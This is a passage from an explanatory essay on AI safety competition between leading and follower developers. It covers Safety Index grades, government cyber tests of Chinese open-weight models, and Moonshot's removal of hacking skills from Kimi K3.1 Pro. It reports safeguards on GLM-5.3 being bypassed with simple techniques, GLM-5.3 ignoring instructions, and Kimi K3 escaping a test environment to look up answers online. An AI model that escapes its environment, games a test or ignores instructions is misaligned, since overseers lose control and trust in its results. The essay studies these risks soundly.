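Sacks called Amodei's September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, makes the same charge at length. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leading companies wanted to turn a short technical lead into a lasting barrier. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford tests and audits more easily than later entrants, much as the fixed cost of safety plans was a greater burden for small meat plants.

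The newspaper also compared the companies' statements with their actions. Amodei's essay appeared a day after reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares. Anthropic had not slowed its work, and its agreements to buy computing power included $45 billion from one supplier and more than $100 billion over ten years from another. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

Global Times has an interest in the dispute, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and the newspaper's article promotes Chinese open-weight models. Its observations may still be right, but they don't show whether the company is sincere or cynical, because a sincere company would also call for a common slowdown while racing if it expected its rivals to continue without it.

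Rules that slow AI development can preserve or reduce a leader's advantage, depending on their design. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If both must wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the leader stays three months ahead. If the wait applies only above a certain level of capability, the leader reaches that level first, and its rival can catch up while the leader waits. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would similarly restrain the leader first. Equal limits on speed would preserve the existing order, and Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

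Other parts of Amodei's plan are harder to explain as self-protection. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that complying with a new federal law should not shield AI companies from lawsuits, and that states should remain free to impose stricter rules in most areas. A company that mainly wanted a comfortable market would normally ask for the opposite. Anthropic also accepted embedded evaluators before any law required them. Still, these commitments are easier to make than a commitment to slow its own development. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has also warned that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose policies they publicly support.

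Even if the leading developers are sincere, they may be the wrong people to write the rules. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should police itself. A government could adopt the proposal for outside evaluators but itself choose the evaluators, set the speed limit and decide whom it covers.

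## What second-tier developers and new entrants have done

Audit rules or limits on development speed that covered only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out the companies close behind them. In late 2026 these included Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai in China.

### How they compete from behind

The best measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models concern hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model and matched what the best closed models could do six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested two older open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to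 The Decoder.

The gap can be very small in other kinds of work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that its newest model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company can therefore be level with the leaders in one skill while being half a year behind in another.

The Chinese developers compete mainly on price and openness. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes their growth abroad to lower prices and improving models. Developers can still earn money from open-weight models. According to TechInformed, anyone may use and modify Moonshot's Kimi K3, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

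Meta can put its AI in front of billions of people who already use its apps. When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it promised answers to questions that other chatbots refused. Mistral appeals to European customers who want a local supplier. A few entrants have made safety their selling point. Safe Superintelligence, for example, announced in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Without customers, a company isn't under pressure to release products, but it also can't lose business by being careless.

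Followers may also face less government delay than leaders. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 for similar reasons. As with new medical devices, the first company to reach a new level of capability may have to wait while officials decide how to respond, so some of the leaders' delays are not evidence of their own caution.

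### Grades for nine developers

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

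The table leaves out two domains, governance and information sharing:

| Company | Score | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C | D | Yes |
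| Meta | 1.32 | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | D- | F | C- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | D- | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D | F | F | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | No |

No company scored higher on existential safety (plans for controlling extremely capable AI) than on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C- for current harms but failed in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This fits the idea that developers neglect rare harms to outsiders before they neglect faults that customers notice, though the experts may have graded existential safety more harshly.

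The grades partly measure openness. Companies decide what to disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, and answering is itself one of the indicators. xAI, which had answered previously, didn't this time and fell from D to F. But Alibaba, which didn't answer, scored within 0.01 of Z.ai, which did, so answering the survey can't explain all the differences in scores.

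Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. The institute organised that statement, so companies gain a little credit for agreeing with the body that grades them.

### Rank, country, openness or age?

The three frontier developers average 2.32 in the Index and the six others 0.75, which is the clearest sign in the Index that companies near the front do more about safety. Within the leading group, short-term competitive rank seems to matter little. Anthropic came first in both editions of the Index, although the three companies kept overtaking one another.

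Country accounts for less of the difference in scores than the national averages suggest. US companies average 1.78 and Chinese companies 0.74, but the US average includes all three leaders. The US followers, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, not far above the Chinese average. xAI scored lower than two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Openness doesn't explain the scores well either. The four followers best known for open-weight models (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) averaged 0.64, while xAI, which sells mainly closed models, scored 0.65.

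Age explains the grades better. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all date from 2023 and are the three companies with failing grades. They average 0.48, compared with 1.02 for the three older followers. New trucking companies likewise broke more rules than established ones. But if age had no effect, the three youngest of six followers would still finish in the bottom three places one time in twenty, which isn't very unlikely for a pattern found after trying several explanations. Young companies also don't always get low grades. Anthropic, founded in 2021, didn't, and it is younger than every other company in the table except those three.

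A company's age and competitive position are also hard to separate, because new companies usually start behind. The institute chose companies mainly by their place on Arena, a ranking of AI models, on April 11, 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then but stayed in the Index as an exception. Following companies over time would help separate the two factors, but the two editions are half a year apart and show only a few changes. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither change is obviously connected to a change in the company's distance from the frontier.

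### Frameworks and system cards that arrive late

Five of the nine companies had clearly published a safety framework by mid-2026, and all five belong to US groups. Anthropic was first, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta in February 2025. xAI published a draft the same month as Meta.

The shared date probably reflects a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, these companies had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. That promise explains the timing at Meta and xAI better than competition does. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, made the same promise, but two years later the Index found no published framework there or at Alibaba or DeepSeek. The Index also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

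A published framework may still have little effect. According to the Index, xAI has no procedure that connects its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Meta and the three leaders have all weakened or dropped their frameworks' promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what rivals do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Counting broken promises would make the leaders look worse than companies that never published a framework, because those companies had no such promises to break.

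Developers publish system cards less consistently. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card, a similar document, about six weeks later. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about three weeks. Moonshot published a technical report on Kimi K3 only after it had put the model on sale. Alibaba did somewhat better than other Chinese companies, and according to the Index, it discloses more than they do about its models' tendency to misbehave.

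Followers have a commercial reason to disclose little, like the drug companies that Kao found were withholding trial results from rivals. But keeping test results secret makes less sense when a developer releases open weights, because rivals can download the model and test it themselves.

### What outside testers found in Chinese models

The most detailed government test is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The two agencies reported their results on July 23.

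One test uses 41 real weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each into a working attack, ideally one that lets the attacker run any code on the target. In another, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
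|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that gave full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3 was therefore well behind, but it could sometimes take over a small, poorly secured network by itself. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm.

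The agencies switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models could do rather than what customers could get from them. That gap is much smaller for an open-weight model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI found the same for GLM-5.2, which also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models did. GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI points out that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

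GLM-5.3 followed in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

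*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. The paper puts GLM-5.3 in the same class as Claude Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help.

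The releases of Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 allow an unusually direct comparison of a leader and a follower at similar capability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to everyone about five months later. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, since cheap open-weight models take its customers, but government testers found similar gaps in the safeguards of Z.ai's previous model. Z.ai's decision was easier because organisations using Mythos had by then found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can also use GLM-5.3.

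Z.ai has the highest safety grade of any Chinese company in the Index. But the Index stopped collecting evidence months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and the grade would have been a poor predictor of what the company did next.

### How Moonshot weakened its own model

Moonshot, which the Index does not grade, made a different choice a month later. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights.

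*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting weaknesses as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

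Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained on everything. Its test used recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, such as the Linux operating system's core. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other models on the same test:

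| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reduced the model's 57-point improvement over K3 by only a sixth. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can also make far more than three attempts.

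The method nevertheless suits open-weight models. Users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, but they have to teach it anything it never learned. That takes data, computing power and skill, so the method should hinder amateurs more than governments or well-funded criminals.

Moonshot's principle behind the cut is that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. This limit is loose, because it rises whenever a leader releases a more dangerous model. It is also easy for a follower to adopt, since it rules out little until the follower catches up. A leader with a closed model can monitor its customers and ban criminals, but Moonshot can do neither once people have the weights, so its model can pose more risk than a closed model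 of equal capability.

### What pressure produced that choice

Several pressures came before the release:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | The White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips |
| July | The UK and US agencies found that K3's safeguards did not stop offensive hacking |
| August | K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up the test's answers online |
| September | CAISI and Anthropic published their findings on GLM-5.3 |
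| October 16 | China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| October 23 | Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro |

China's proposal probably came too late to cause Moonshot's decision, because the draft was published only one week before the launch and Moonshot had to remove the material before or during training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that use AI to find weaknesses. Moonshot may have known what was coming, since Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access with several large technology companies by July. The draft also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, which gives an open-weight developer a reason not to provoke the government.

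The events of July and August fit the timing better. They also drew attention to Moonshot in particular while it was reportedly planning to go public. A company preparing to go public has more reason than usual to avoid a scandal, as the franchise value argument predicts.

Moonshot made the removal despite pressure from rivals. *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been catching up with Kimi K3 on industry rankings. On Moonshot's hacking test, K3.1 Pro came second to DeepSeek's model, which it would have beaten without the removal. However, Moonshot probably didn't lose many sales, because few ordinary customers choose a model for its ability to attack the Linux kernel, and the released model still nearly matched Opus 5.5 at coding.

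Moonshot and Z.ai are both Chinese developers that publish their models' weights and trail the leaders by months. In the autumn of 2026, Moonshot trained hacking skill out of K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai released a comparable model with safeguards that simple tricks could defeat. The two companies' competitive positions are too similar to explain this difference. Outside scrutiny might explain it, since much of it had fallen on Moonshot by the time it was training K3.1 Pro, but Moonshot's managers may just have been more worried.

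### Copying the leaders, and releases that nobody can undo

A follower can save money on safety by copying methods that a leader has published. Suppose again that a $50 million research programme would prevent $1 of harm per customer. A developer with 20 million customers would get a benefit of only $20 million, so the programme wouldn't be worthwhile. If a leader publishes the results, the same developer might get that benefit by copying them for $5 million. Weak safety work is therefore harder to excuse at a second-tier developer than at the first company to face the problem.

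The failing grades for risk assessment suggest that many followers don't take advantage of this. One reason may be that customers can't see the work, however cheap it is. Another is that some of the leaders' most useful safeguards don't work with open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI can filter requests, monitor accounts and block abusive customers because the model runs on computers they control. An open-weight developer can do this for its own hosted service, but a criminal can avoid these controls by downloading the model and running it elsewhere.

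Developers that trail the leaders may copy their capabilities more readily than their safety measures. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of improving K3 by training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. This technique, called distillation, can pass on a model's skills but not the filters and monitoring that surround it.

Publishing weights is also irreversible because nobody can withdraw copies that people have downloaded, which is why AISI described a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can end the exposure by fixing the flaw or withdrawing the model. A mistake in an open release can therefore do more harm, and society should want more testing beforehand. But the developer's incentive to test may be weaker, because it doesn't run the copies and investigators may struggle to trace an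 attack to its model.

One easy precaution is to offer a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights, though the delay protects people only if the developer is willing to change its plans. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro as hosted services about 11 or 12 days before their weights were due. This gave the UK and US agencies time to test K3, but they published their concerns about its safeguards only four days before the weights were due, and Moonshot went ahead with the release.

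### Can a race to the top reach every developer?

Amodei's "race to the top", in which rivals copy one developer's careful practices, is most plausible when customers can see the problem, because any developer that solves it puts pressure on the rest. In April 2025, for example, users complained that an update had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI promised fixes within days.

A follower may also influence the leaders. Moonshot published a test of its model with and without hacking material, which companies rarely do. Maier suggests that other developers, open and closed, could be asked for the same comparison.

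Pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough, which is a weakness of the race-to-the-top argument. Safety frameworks are often the main example of such a race, but Meta's came 17 months after Anthropic's, and several companies still have none. If a follower matches a leader's capabilities after 7 months but adopts its safety practices after 17, it has the capabilities without the practices for 10 months. This gap is only illustrative because the figures come from different companies and kinds of work, but they suggest that safety practices can spread more slowly than the capabilities they are meant to control.

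One careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, especially if it publishes its model weights, so better average safety offers limited protection. This is a reason to add a legal minimum to the race to the top, not to abandon it. Law already seems to have some effect. The Index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as US and European compliance deadlines approached.

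A minimum safety standard in one country does little to address model weights released from another. China's draft controls would cover some AI models that its companies deploy abroad. They would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. GLM-5.3 was public before China proposed the controls.
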